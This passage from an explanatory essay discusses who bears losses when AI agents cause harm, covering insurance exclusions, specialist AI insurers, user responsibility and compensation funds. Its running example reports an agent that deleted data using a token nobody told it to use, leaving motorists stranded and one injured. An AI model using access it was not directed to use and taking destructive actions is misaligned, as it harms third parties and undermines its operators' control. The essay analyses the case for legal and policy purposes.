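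The phrase "arising out of" could hurt the motorist whose brakes failed because a maintenance record was missing. PocketOS's insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the agent's deletion of data, while PocketOS could answer that it arose out of a worn brake. If the insurer won, the motorist might have a valid claim against a company that could not pay it. The exclusion would make little difference to the stranded motorists, because their lost time was neither bodily injury nor property damage.

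Insurers are understandably cautious because they have little past claims data and because one faulty model can cause losses for many customers at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of claims.

Cyber insurance may fit agents better, but most policies require a security event such as unauthorised access. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), an agent can cause a loss without such an event, especially when it uses access that the company deliberately gave it. The PocketOS agent is a borderline case because PocketOS had created the token, but nobody had told the agent to use it.

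Most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, though Claims Journal reports that some are discussing exclusions. One possible exclusion would apply to a single model's failure across many organisations, and another to costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, also describes a divided market in which policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

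Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes a Canadian firm that sells only AI liability insurance, covering both businesses that use AI and those that supply it. Testudo offers American companies up to $8.5 million of AI liability cover, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. That limit is easily enough for the loss in the example, but perhaps not for the losses from a fault that affected hundreds of a deployer's customers.

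Some of the new insurers also try to prevent accidents. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC combines a safety standard with independent audits, in which testers try to make agents fail, and sets prices according to the results. Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

Insurance premiums must depend on the precautions a deployer takes. If an insurer charged the deployer in the example the same premium with or without the approval step, the deployer would save €5,000 by skipping it. A discount of more than €5,000 would make the step worthwhile, and the insurer could afford this because, with the model fixed, the step reduces expected claims by €8,000. If the law required small deployers to buy insurance on these terms, it could make them more careful than liability alone would.

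### Users who chose the agent

A user's choice to use an agent that they knew could make mistakes is no reason for a third party to bear the loss. The motorists at the rental counters had not chosen PocketOS's agent and probably did not know it existed. A supplier may argue that the user should bear the loss because of that choice, but at most the choice affects who should pay the motorists.

The argument is stronger between a business user and its suppliers, because a business can decide which tasks are safe to delegate, limit the agent's access, buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. Herbosch argues that if a doctor uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate, holding only the developer accountable would make little sense. That supports holding PocketOS responsible for where it put the token, but not for a flaw in the model.

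People who know that agents make mistakes may still be unable to supervise one. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

The argument is weakest for consumers. Someone who asks an agent to manage household bills usually cannot test the model, negotiate the terms or buy specialist insurance. Herbosch argues that users should be more accountable the better able they are to make an informed decision about using the system. On that view, a consumer should rarely pay for an agent's unexpected act, but may fairly be held responsible for requesting the harm or ignoring a specific warning they could understand and act on.

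Anthropic's commercial terms exclude consumer use, which falls under separate *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anysphere's public terms apply the same clause on automatic execution to hobbyists and to companies that have no separate agreement. Under EU law, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers, so a clause that binds a company might not bind a European hobbyist. A clear setting that requires approval before irreversible acts would help consumers elsewhere more than a long contract that describes the risk.

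### Compensation funds

Herbosch also sees a strong case for society to bear some of the risk, because early use of AI can lead to improvements that benefit people who never paid for them. A compensation fund is one way to spread that risk.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect bank depositors. These schemes would compensate people when the harm was unforeseeable or a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. AI companies would have to join the scheme for their sector and pay in advance, with riskier companies paying more. A victim who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

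The paper also describes a narrower proposal by Pearl for a fund for people hurt in self-driving car crashes in the United States. A federal road safety agency would run the fund, and buyers and sellers would finance it through a tax on the cars. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in efforts to improve designs. The fund would pay full compensation, but only for injuries and deaths.

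Mackey, the chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, proposes in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* that deployers of certain high-risk systems be required to buy insurance or pay into a common fund. Victims would not have to prove fault if the deployer had followed approved procedures. Mackey concedes that the scheme would take years of international coordination and fit poorly with American legal culture. Charging only deployers would also give developers no direct reason to improve their models.

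Funds can pay victims faster and more cheaply than courts, but they are expensive to set up and often less transparent than a trial. No-fault schemes that replace lawsuits can encourage carelessness and typically pay only part of the loss. If both companies in the example paid a flat fee whatever they did, neither would take its precaution, and the expected loss would stay at €20,000. A discount of more than €5,000 for the approval step and more than €4,000 for the model fix would give the companies a reason to take both precautions, but the fund would need to check that they had done so.

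A fund might help the motorist who broke a leg after a careful company's agent made an unusual error, and who would get nothing under negligence law. It would probably not help people who lost only a morning. Pearl's fund would exclude them, and *The AI Liability Puzzle* reports a widespread view that guarantee schemes should cover only substantial losses.
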